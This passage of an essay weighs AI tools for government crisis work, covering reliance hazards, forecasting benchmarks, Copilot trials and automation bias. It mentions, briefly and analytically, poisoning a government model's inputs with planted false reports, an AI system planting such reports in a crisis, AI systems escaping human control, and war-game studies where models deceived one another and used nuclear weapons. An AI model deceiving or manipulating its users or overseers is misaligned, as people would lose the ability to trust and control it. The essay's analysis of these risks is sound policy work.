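A written forecast might also change how much blame the minister gets. If an inquiry could later find a 15 per cent warning in the minister's papers, missing the attack might bring nine times as much blame as a false alarm, rather than three. The threshold for acting would then drop from 25 to 10 per cent, so the minister would have a reason to disconnect the hospitals. But a minister who foresees this also has a reason not to ask for a forecast.

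One critic of Vaintrob's paper on the adoption gap objected more broadly that governments' unwillingness to regulate is holding up good AI regulation, and that greater competence would not change this. Proponents answered that a government needs both willingness and competence. They also suggested that people who had seen a government do things well might trust it with more, including the oversight of AI. Another commenter thought this route very indirect, because making the whole government more competent would take years and the public would take even longer to notice.

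### How reliance could weaken a government

Other critics start from the opposite expectation, that the tools will be good enough for officials to depend on. Their argument also has four premises:

1. Officials will come to rely on AI tools because the tools are useful most of the time.
2. Reliance will expose the government to failures that it did not face before.
3. These failures will be most damaging in an AI crisis, when a supplier or its model may be part of the problem.
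4. Safeguards will not keep up with reliance.

The conclusion is that AI could help a government through its ordinary years and leave it worse off in the emergency that matters most.

Vaintrob accepts much of the second premise. The paper's list of risks includes weaker oversight of AI companies, unsafe deployment, and people using a democratic government's AI systems to subvert it. Separating the hazards by what goes wrong is more useful for a government deciding what precautions to take.

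If a government depends on a company's model for a task, it cannot do the task when the company withdraws, changes or loses the model, and this could happen at a bad moment. Dependence is also a political danger. The critic who blamed governments' unwillingness to regulate also argued that officials who depend on AI will be reluctant to restrict it because doing so would hurt them, and asked whether a government that ran on Microsoft Office would ban it if it proved dangerous. Vaintrob similarly worries that companies could use their position as suppliers to evade oversight, and suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it.

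When many offices use the same model, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose three offices judge separately whether an attack is under way, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all ask the same model the same question and accept its answer, they may all miss it close to 20 per cent of the time. A minister who receives three matching reports will probably think they confirm each other. Some measures that speed up adoption could increase this risk. For instance, Vaintrob wants to let agencies reuse each other's security approvals, which would save a lot of work but would also steer them towards the same few products.

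Someone can manipulate an AI tool through the model itself or through its inputs. Vaintrob warns that officials may unknowingly rely on systems that somebody has shaped to favour a particular agenda in ways that are hard to detect. An outsider without access to the model could instead plant false reports on websites that a government system uses. The tool that analyses public sources would be especially exposed, and in an AI crisis an AI system might plant the reports.

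Loss of skill is slower and easier to overlook. Junior analysts learn to judge evidence partly by writing first drafts and having a senior colleague criticize them in detail. If a model writes the drafts, the department may work faster for years while fewer of its staff learn to do the work unaided. The people whom Vaintrob wants ready to take over from a failed system would then lack the skills to do so.

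Finally, AI tools may give too much power to whoever controls them. Those people could read sensitive data, decide which officials get access, or build in behaviour that their successors find hard to reverse. Even without bad intentions, agencies that use AI well may take over work from others and gain power that nobody voted to give them. Unlike the other hazards, this one grows as the tools get better. Critics of the paper noted that making a government more effective is not always an improvement, because governments often act against the interests of their own people.

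Buying from a second company, perhaps the most obvious precaution, would deal with only some of this.

| Hazard | Would a second supplier help? | Another precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier dependence | Yes, if staff can switch quickly | Keep a model that the government can run itself |
| Shared errors | Only if the second model makes different mistakes | Have one office reach its judgement without AI |
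| Manipulation | Often, if someone has tampered with the model; probably not, if both models read the same false reports | Trace important claims back to their sources |
| Loss of skill | No | Hold regular exercises with the tools switched off |
| Power for whoever controls the system | No | Divide control and let outsiders inspect the records |

Most of these precautions take time or money and show little benefit until something goes wrong. A government that underspends on flood defences may also underspend on these precautions, which lends some support to the fourth premise.

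Proponents mainly dispute the argument's underlying assumption that a government which holds back will stay independent. An agency without AI expertise has to take companies' word for what their models can do, or hire outsiders to tell it. If it then adopts AI in a hurry, its position will be weaker still. Proponents expect governments to depend on AI companies either way, and think they can manage that dependence better by starting early and training their own experts.

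The reply is convincing about skill and about dependence on any one company, but less so about the reluctance to regulate. Experts and a choice of suppliers would help officials stand up to one company, but might not make them willing to restrict a technology that all their departments use.

### Ignored or trusted too much

These two kinds of sceptic disagree about how officials will behave. A rough formula shows where. Let *r* be the share of decisions that officials change because of a tool, *a* the chance that a change is for the better, *G* the average gain from a good change and *H* the average harm from a bad one. The tool's average effect on each decision is then

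*r* × (*a* × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *H*).

Sceptics who expect decision-makers to ignore the tool think *r* is close to zero, so it would do little good or harm. Critics who fear that decision-makers will rely on it think *r* will be large and the harm from bad changes may exceed the gain from good ones. These two views cannot both be right about the same decision. The formula leaves out some harms, though. A department could lose skills by automating its paperwork even if no minister ever took the tool's advice.

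Some people in government could easily ignore AI tools while others trust them too much. A minister might ignore the AI system while the staff who write the minister's briefing follow it closely, so that its errors reach the minister under an official's name. Leaders might also accept only the answers that suit them. That would be worse than ignoring the tool altogether, because those answers would add confidence to decisions the leaders were already going to make.

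American and Israeli experience in the 1970s suggests that a tool designed to make officials respect analysis more could either help or do harm. It would have helped during the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when, as Betts notes, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to careful analysis. It would have been dangerous before the October 1973 war, when the mistake was largely the reverse: people disregarded signs of an attack because the finished analysis had played down the chance of war.

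The argument that better forecasts would not change what officials do holds only if officials in past crises had clear enough warnings in time to act, and failed to act for reasons a better forecast would not have changed. It also requires that presenting the same forecast differently, or agreeing in advance on what action it would trigger, makes little difference. If officials lacked information in a large share of those crises, the argument is much weaker.

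Critics who fear that governments will rely too much on AI need different evidence. They would have to show that officials would follow wrong advice from AI often enough to outweigh the benefit of right advice, that different models would make many of the same mistakes, and that governments could not replace a lost model within the days a crisis allows. They would also have to show that a government that waits would end up less dependent than one that starts now, rather than becoming dependent later and in more of a hurry.

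## How accurate AI forecasts are on the questions governments ask

In researchers' tests, the leading AI systems do about as well as some of the best human forecasters. Most of the test questions were about the coming weeks and months. A minister in an AI crisis would ask rather different questions, and how far the results apply to those depends on how the tests worked.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

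Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that attackers will exploit each of three software flaws this month (the figures are invented).

| Flaw | Forecast | Did attackers exploit it? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | No (0) | 0.09 |
| C | 0.1 | Yes (1) | 0.81 |

The Brier score is 0.94/3, or about 0.31. Someone who knew nothing could have scored 0.25 by answering 50 per cent every time. This forecaster did worse, almost entirely because of one confident mistake.

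The score also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. But because the error is squared, small errors add very little. Forecasting a zero chance for an event with a 2 per cent chance adds only 0.0004 to the expected score. An error of that size hardly matters for most questions, but it matters to a government if the event is a catastrophe.

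Some results use the Brier Index, which converts the Brier score to a scale where higher is better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives the formula as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 50.

### From a question to a probability

The system that led the best-known public ranking in July 2026 came from a company called Cassi AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how it works:

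1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves up-to-date material.
3. It filters out whatever is irrelevant or too old.
4. Several models each make a forecast.
5. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final estimate.

If the question were whether more than 20 hospitals will cancel operations by Friday, the sub-questions might be how many hospitals use the affected software, how many have repaired it, and how long earlier outages lasted.

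Murphy built a system in which a model chooses each search based on what it has found so far. After each search, the model updates its notes, which contain its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. It can take up to ten steps. Keeping these notes raised the Brier Index by 3 points with one of Google's models but made no clear difference with one of OpenAI's. Murphy runs the system five times and averages the answers, because different searches turn up different evidence. On one question, all five runs began at 50 per cent, but their final answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An official who ran such a system only once could get a very different answer from a colleague who ran it on the same question.

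### Parity on ForecastBench

Cassi ranked first on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with superforecasters. As Epoch AI points out, the questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the models cannot have learned the answers in training.

Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from statistical series, such as whether a share price, a temperature or a count of violent incidents will be higher on a certain date than it is today. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where many people have already bet on an event or estimated its chance. A prediction market contract that pays £1 if the event happens and trades at 36p implies a chance of about 36 per cent.

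In July 2026, the institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's p-value means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41 per cent of the time. Results like these show only that the data are too noisy to tell two forecasters apart, not that the two are equal.

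AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because many of them require judgement about one-off events.

The institute listed several caveats. It had last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and the statistical method linking those forecasts to today's questions becomes less reliable with time. The ranking could change as more events resolve. The margins of error overlap so much that the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than beating them. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

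### What Good Judgment objects to

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work to governments and businesses, replied within days. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first criticises the human baseline. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update them. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their estimates as news comes in, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. The human sample is also small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that it consists of 39 people forecasting on one day, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered up to 3,076 questions, all different from the ones the humans answered.

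The second complaint is that ForecastBench's questions are too easy, or at least the wrong kind. Good Judgment takes its topics from people who have decisions to make. ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system can answer both fairly well by looking up records. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters add that so many AI systems enter that one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

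The third complaint is that models may copy the market. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, so a model could do well by repeating the crowd's forecast. Good Judgment points to an older model, GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest rate decisions. An AI system did as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters did better than the market. The bank makes only about eight such decisions a year, so the test is small.

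Copying market forecasts would be a serious weakness in an emergency. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply to imply that interest rates would stop rising. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. An AI system that copied market prices would have changed its forecast too.

Dominus tested the copying objection on 423,396 resolved forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the lucky results expected in so many tests. The comparison is a little unfair to entrants, because the price they received was ten days older. But 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no higher than they would have by submitting that older price unchanged.

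The institute also ran its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Simple AI models without the price | 51.5 |
| Simple AI models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The simple models did barely better than answering 50 per cent to every question when they weren't given the market price, and slightly worse than the price itself when they were. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did better than copying the price. Dominus tested those two separately, because other people had singled them out beforehand, and found that each also beat the market price on the due date (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters).

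The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36 per cent was "about right". Because both sides had the prices, copying does not make the comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters unfair, but it means the comparison measures how much each can improve on a price. Murphy found that this was hard for some leading systems. On 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025, neither Cassi's system at the time nor one based on xAI's Grok was significantly better overall than a baseline that used no AI, only the market price where there was one and the base rate elsewhere. Murphy's own system did beat the baseline, mainly on dataset questions.

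These index scores can be compared only with others from the same day. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their score had dropped to 75.6 with no change in their forecasts, because the benchmark rescales everyone's scores as its questions get harder.

### Bots against professionals

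The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate series called FutureEval, in which AI bots compete with professional forecasters it chose for their track records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* praised the series for keeping its human benchmark up to date and said the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", which was true of the results published by then.

In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus asked ten professional forecasters 99 questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus made a team of the ten bots that did best on other questions, so that luck on the questions they shared with the professionals would not help them qualify. One question of a kind a government might well ask was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply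 chain risk on 1 May (it was).

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and *h* is the probability the humans gave it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
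| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In Metaculus's contest for the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters beat the bots by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001). The bots' score of −20.03 against the professionals means roughly that where the professionals gave the true outcome a 50 per cent chance, the bots gave it 41 per cent. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, reports that the gap had almost vanished. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals a lead of 0.26 points a question in the summer contest, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). On the same scale, the bots would have given the true outcome 49.9 per cent where the professionals gave it 50.

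The summer interval in the table is a rough calculation from that p-value, and it is wide enough that either side could be ahead by about six points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A government that pooled every forecasting product on the market would probably do worse than one that picked a few good ones.

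Good Judgment's complaint about the frozen baseline largely doesn't apply to these results, because the professionals were new to the questions, worked as a team and competed in the same season as the bots. The worry that one AI entry among many will win by luck doesn't apply either. The copying complaint still partly applies. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts, and the standard prompt for its own bots contains no market price, but a bot that searches the web could still find one where it exists.

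The complaint about the questions is still mostly valid. Metaculus writes a wide variety of questions, including ones that ask for a number, but all the spring questions resolved within about five months, so they provide little evidence of how well people or AI can forecast three years ahead. They also come already written, with precise rules for resolving them, unlike the questions ministers ask.

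### When a less accurate model still helps

A government usually has an estimate already, from its analysts or a statistical model, and wants to know whether adding an AI forecast would improve it. It rarely has to choose between an AI forecast and a superforecaster's. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can help. It has a replacement advantage if it is more accurate than the existing forecast, and combination value if combining the two forecasts reduces the error. A model can have combination value even if it is less accurate than the existing forecast.

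Let *g* be the existing forecast, *f* the model's forecast and *y* the outcome. The disagreement between the forecasts is *d* = *f* − *g*, and the error of the existing forecast is *e* = *g* − *y*. Moving the existing forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the model's gives *g* + *wd*, whose error is *e* + *wd*. Its Brier score is the average of that error squared:

E[*e*²] + 2*w*E[*de*] + *w*²E[*d*²].

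E[ ] means the average over many questions. The first term is the existing forecast's own Brier score. The whole expression is smallest when

*w* = −E[*de*] / E[*d*²],

and the Brier score then falls by

E[*de*]² / E[*d*²].

Whether the model adds anything to the existing forecast depends on E[*de*], the average product of the model's disagreement with that forecast (*d*) and the forecast's error (*e*). It is negative when the model tends to give a higher figure where the existing forecast was too low and a lower one where it was too high. If the disagreements are unrelated to the errors, E[*de*] is zero and the model adds nothing, however large the disagreements are.

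Suppose E[*d*²] = 0.04, so the two forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, and E[*de*] = −0.008. The best weight is 0.008/0.04 = 0.2, and the gain is 0.008²/0.04 = 0.0016. If the existing forecast has a Brier score of 0.08, the combination scores 0.0784, or 2 per cent better. The model alone (*w* = 1) would score 0.08 − 0.016 + 0.04 = 0.104, or 30 per cent worse. In general, a model is more accurate than the existing forecast only when its best weight is above one half.

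Even a gain of 2 per cent can change a decision. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack on a group of hospitals at 4 per cent and the model's forecast is 24 per cent. If the model's forecast gets a weight of 0.2, the combined forecast is 8 per cent. In the earlier example, disconnecting hospitals from a supplier benefited the country on average once the chance of an attack passed 5 per cent, so using the combined forecast would change the decision to disconnecting them.

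Tiwari and colleagues tested whether AI models could improve existing forecasts on 4,974 resolved questions from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical series. After calibration, the best single model was 24.94 per cent worse than the existing forecasts. But combining the existing forecasts with those of four models, using weights learned from earlier questions, improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35 per cent (95 per cent interval 1.80 to 4.90). On a later set of 1,173 questions that the researchers had held back, the gain was about as large, but the interval included zero. The models were small or fairly old, could be downloaded by anyone and had no access to search, so the experiment shows that weak models can help but not how much the best current systems would add.

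The models helped most where few people had worked on the existing forecast. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 for the markets and crowds with the least participation and 0.03 for those with the most. A forecast from a few overworked analysts is presumably closer to the low-participation case. The models also helped more when they had not seen the existing forecast. Showing it to them roughly halved their combination value, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. An agency that wants a second opinion from an AI system should therefore get its answer before telling it what the analysts think. Most commercial systems will search for other people's forecasts on their own, so the agency may have to block some of those searches.

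### Questions about what to do

Ministers mostly want to know what will happen if they do something, and AI systems have a weaker record on such conditional questions. Alexander (2026) talked to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and reported that the institute had tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier. It had found the AI systems of the time significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. They were working on a new benchmark that should measure this better.

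Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose ministers usually disconnect hospitals only when an attack is already severe. Hospitals that disconnect will then cancel more operations than hospitals that do not, and a correct forecast of this might seem to show that disconnecting them does harm. The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares the two choices for the same attack. Only one of those choices can be made in a real attack, so nobody can score the comparison. The institute's researchers are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. However, a game's rules are much more regular than a government's.

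AI forecasting systems also often contradict themselves on related questions because they answer each one separately. A briefing might give a 25 per cent chance that more than 10 hospitals will close and a 30 per cent chance that more than 20 will, although the second can't be more likely than the first. A minister who noticed would reasonably stop trusting both forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. It reduced contradictions by 82 to 90 per cent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent. The problem therefore looks fixable, at least for small groups of questions whose logical links someone has already spelled out.

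Forecasts about AI itself have been unusually poor. Alexander reports that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. The misses are nearly all in the same direction, though a single surprise at 5 per cent proves little and some experts doubt that there is a special problem. Good Judgment reports that in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Five months later, the institute announced likely parity.

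This is especially worrying for AI crises, since someone who underestimates what AI systems can do will probably also underestimate how soon one could cause an emergency. The usual advice to forecasters is sound in ordinary times but may make this problem worse. The prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly.

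### A crisis without precedents

In the first AI crisis of its kind, a forecasting system would lack most of what helps it in these tests. It would have no market price to use on the first morning, and the simple models did poorly without one, which suggests they had relied on it heavily. Those models had few tools, and the better Metaculus bots did well without being given a price, so a good system that can search might lose much less accuracy. But the news it found would come from reporters who did not yet understand the event.

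The base rate would also be unreliable, because it depends on which incidents count as similar. One disaster among 20 incidents gives a rate of 5 per cent, but including 200 milder incidents lowers it to about 0.5 per cent. Matching superforecasters is also less reassuring here, because AI and people could be equally poor at answering the question.

A good Brier score also would not show that a system was reliable on very unlikely events. As the 2 per cent example suggests, a system that treated remote dangers as impossible would lose hardly any points. The agent in Murphy's system cannot submit a probability below 2 per cent. This limit is a sensible precaution against overconfidence in a tournament, but it would lead the agent to give the same forecast for a danger with a 1 in 50 chance and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance, which a government would need to tell apart when deciding how much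 to spend on each.

Combining forecasts would not solve this problem, because the weight given to each forecast is based on past questions. The method that Tiwari and colleagues tested returns the existing forecast until 150 questions have resolved, and nobody will have that many resolved questions about AI systems that escaped human control.

Still, many of the questions in such a crisis would be fairly ordinary, such as how many hospitals will have installed a repair by Friday, how long a cloud provider will take to restore service, and whether a foreign regulator will act before the weekend. These questions have precedents even if the crisis as a whole does not. AI systems can also answer many of them quickly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do a week's worth of his research in half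 an hour. A year earlier, he doubted that such systems could compete with the best people. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. The professionals who matched the bots on Metaculus had three days for each question. When ministers meet every seven hours, the realistic alternative to an AI forecast is whatever a tired official can put together before the next meeting.

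The quick answers would be most useful if officials already knew how far to trust them. Before a crisis, a government could begin testing an AI system on the routine questions its analysts already answer, without showing it their estimates, and score both sets of forecasts. After a year or two, officials would know roughly how much weight to give the system's forecasts of hospital outages and supply delays. They would still have to decide for themselves how much weight to give its estimate of the chance that the AI behind the crisis will do something no AI has done before.

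## Whether officials decide better with AI analysis and advice

Governments buy AI tools hoping that staff will work faster, the tools' analysis will be sound, and their users will make better decisions. Faster work and sound analysis don't guarantee better decisions. A summary written in 12 minutes instead of 40 may be wrong, and a minister may ignore a correct one. Governments have mostly measured time saved, which is the easiest of the three to ask staff about.

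### Time saved

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British government staff had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. This figure comes from a survey that 7,115 of them answered by choosing a range of minutes. The analysts used the midpoint of each range and counted anything over an hour as 60 minutes. About 17 per cent noticed no clear saving. The trial had no comparison group, so the figure depends on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

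The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. After adjusting for job, background and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This may still be too high, because the licences went to staff who had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and the estimate relies on self-reports.

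Better models have not obviously raised these figures. Japan's Digital Agency surveyed 6,439 officials about the government's own AI system in August and September 2026, nearly two years after the British trial. It estimated a saving of 1.83 hours a week, or about 22 minutes per working day, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026). The tools and surveys differ too much for a close comparison, but the similar savings suggest that something other than the model may limit how much time an office worker saves.

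The least favourable British result is in the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave out 1,000 licences and analysed diaries from 300 users. The analysts counted time as lost if the user had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned image generation and scheduling into net losses of time. Some users spent the saved time on more demanding work and others on a lunchtime walk. The department found no good evidence that the savings had made anyone more productive, though it had collected little data on that.

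The department also watched a few people do short tasks, in six sessions with Copilot and five without. An analyst marked the results without knowing which sessions had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
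| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

A few unusually good or bad participants could easily explain these numbers. But it is worrying that people were slower and less accurate at data analysis with Copilot, even though the diarists had reported saving a lot of time on such work and 72 per cent of them were satisfied with the tool. Users may be wrong about how much a tool helps them.

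Summarising reports matters most in a crisis. The British model timetable gives staff an hour to turn departments' reports into a briefing, and saving 30 minutes would leave them time to check the facts.

### Quality of the work

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Ireland's central bank, which is better evidence on quality. The researchers let 143 staff choose between a document task and a data task, then gave a randomly selected half of them an AI tool based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the tool.

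On the document task, staff answered questions about an insurance company's financial report. Those with AI scored 17 per cent higher and took 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for those without it. The people who had done worst on a preliminary test gained most. On the data task, those with AI scored 12 per cent lower and were no faster.

On the document task, the AI group did well when the answer was in one section of the report and badly when they had to gather it from throughout, a difference the average hides. Preparing a crisis briefing is more like the second case, since officials have to combine reports from many departments and notice where the reports conflict. Current models handle long documents and data much better than GPT-4o did, so the trial might well come out differently today, but a government would have to rerun it to find out.

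Office trials of Copilot showed a similar weakness. The Government Digital Service reported that policy teams struggled with it when the subject was subtle or sources contained contrasting opinions. At the Department for Business and Trade, legal and policy staff found it less suitable than human resources and communications staff did. Of all the participants who kept diaries, 22 per cent had seen it present false or misleading information as fact. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found it useful for basic administration but of limited value for complex work, partly because security restrictions had reduced its quality.

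### Models following a real war

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on the war between Iran, Israel and the United States, which broke out on 28 February 2026, too late for the models to have learned about it in training.

Researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions whose answers could be checked against later events, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. For each question, five models received news articles published before the chosen moment and gave a probability. The researchers deliberately left in repetition and conflicting reports, which a real analyst would also face.

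The score was 1 minus the average gap between the model's probability and the outcome, so a model that always answered 50 per cent would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic questions, at 0.79, and worst on questions about the war spreading and about political signals, both at 0.67. This is a problem for governments, because ministers probably need more help judging an enemy's intentions than forecasting gas prices.

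Early scores did not reliably predict later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 on the eve of the war, the highest of the five. Four days later, on questions about more countries joining in and sending ground troops, it scored 0.35, the lowest. Each score covered only three questions, so luck played a large part, but an official in a crisis would have no more evidence than that.

Some of the models' mistakes resemble ones people make. The day before the first strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a lot of weight to reports of progress in talks and tended to treat the American military build-up as a bargaining tactic. Gemini also gave Britain a markedly higher chance of joining the war than the other models did, apparently because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it.

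The study did not compare the models with human forecasters, so the score of 0.72 does not show whether a government's own analysts would have done better. Unlike the Brier score, this score also rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected gap of 0.42, while a forecast of 100 per cent has an expected gap of 0.30. Some outcomes also depended on the cut-off date, because an event that had not happened by mid-March could still happen in April. Li and colleagues therefore treat the numbers as secondary to their reading of the models' reasoning, which they often found strong.

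### Models playing national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models make the decisions for eight countries that could negotiate, arm or attack in imaginary crises. All five models they tested, which are now obsolete, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

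Newer models reason much better about their opponents, but this has not made them more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, from February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned carefully about what the other side believed. In about 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, and no model ever chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

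A model that plays a ruthless leader in a game might still give cautious advice to an official, and a scenario about nuclear rivals makes conflict in the game more likely. The results apply more directly to automated scenario planning, in which models play foreign governments. If the simulated leaders almost never back down, the tool will exaggerate the danger of every option that depends on an opponent backing down.

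### Whether advice improves people's judgement

Sound analysis helps only if people use it well. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people forecast six events. Some could consult an AI assistant told to reason like a superforecaster, while others had one told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

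Both groups with the stronger assistants were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group, so even the flawed assistant helped. One unusual question partly explains why the good assistant was hardly better than the flawed one. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the flawed one by 29 per cent.

IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a larger test called the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, 2023) describes how 1,085 people used one of the competing systems to answer 398 questions over eight months. Skilled forecasters who saw a machine's forecasts did better than those who saw only historical data. The machine forecasts came from statistical models that extended past trends and were much simpler than today's AI, so the benefit did not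 depend on having an advanced model.

People can also accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military scenario. After giving a first answer, participants could receive a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and change their minds.

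People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. When governments introduce AI tools, a short training course might therefore move staff from too little trust to too much. The participants were members of the public, though, and a trained air defence officer might behave differently.

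People often trust AI too much or too little. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was. As models improve, officials who overrule them may therefore do more harm than good on questions where the model has a strong record.

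### The hybrid confirmation tree

One way to limit automation bias is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple procedure for yes-or-no questions:

1. A person and a model answer the question separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer is final.

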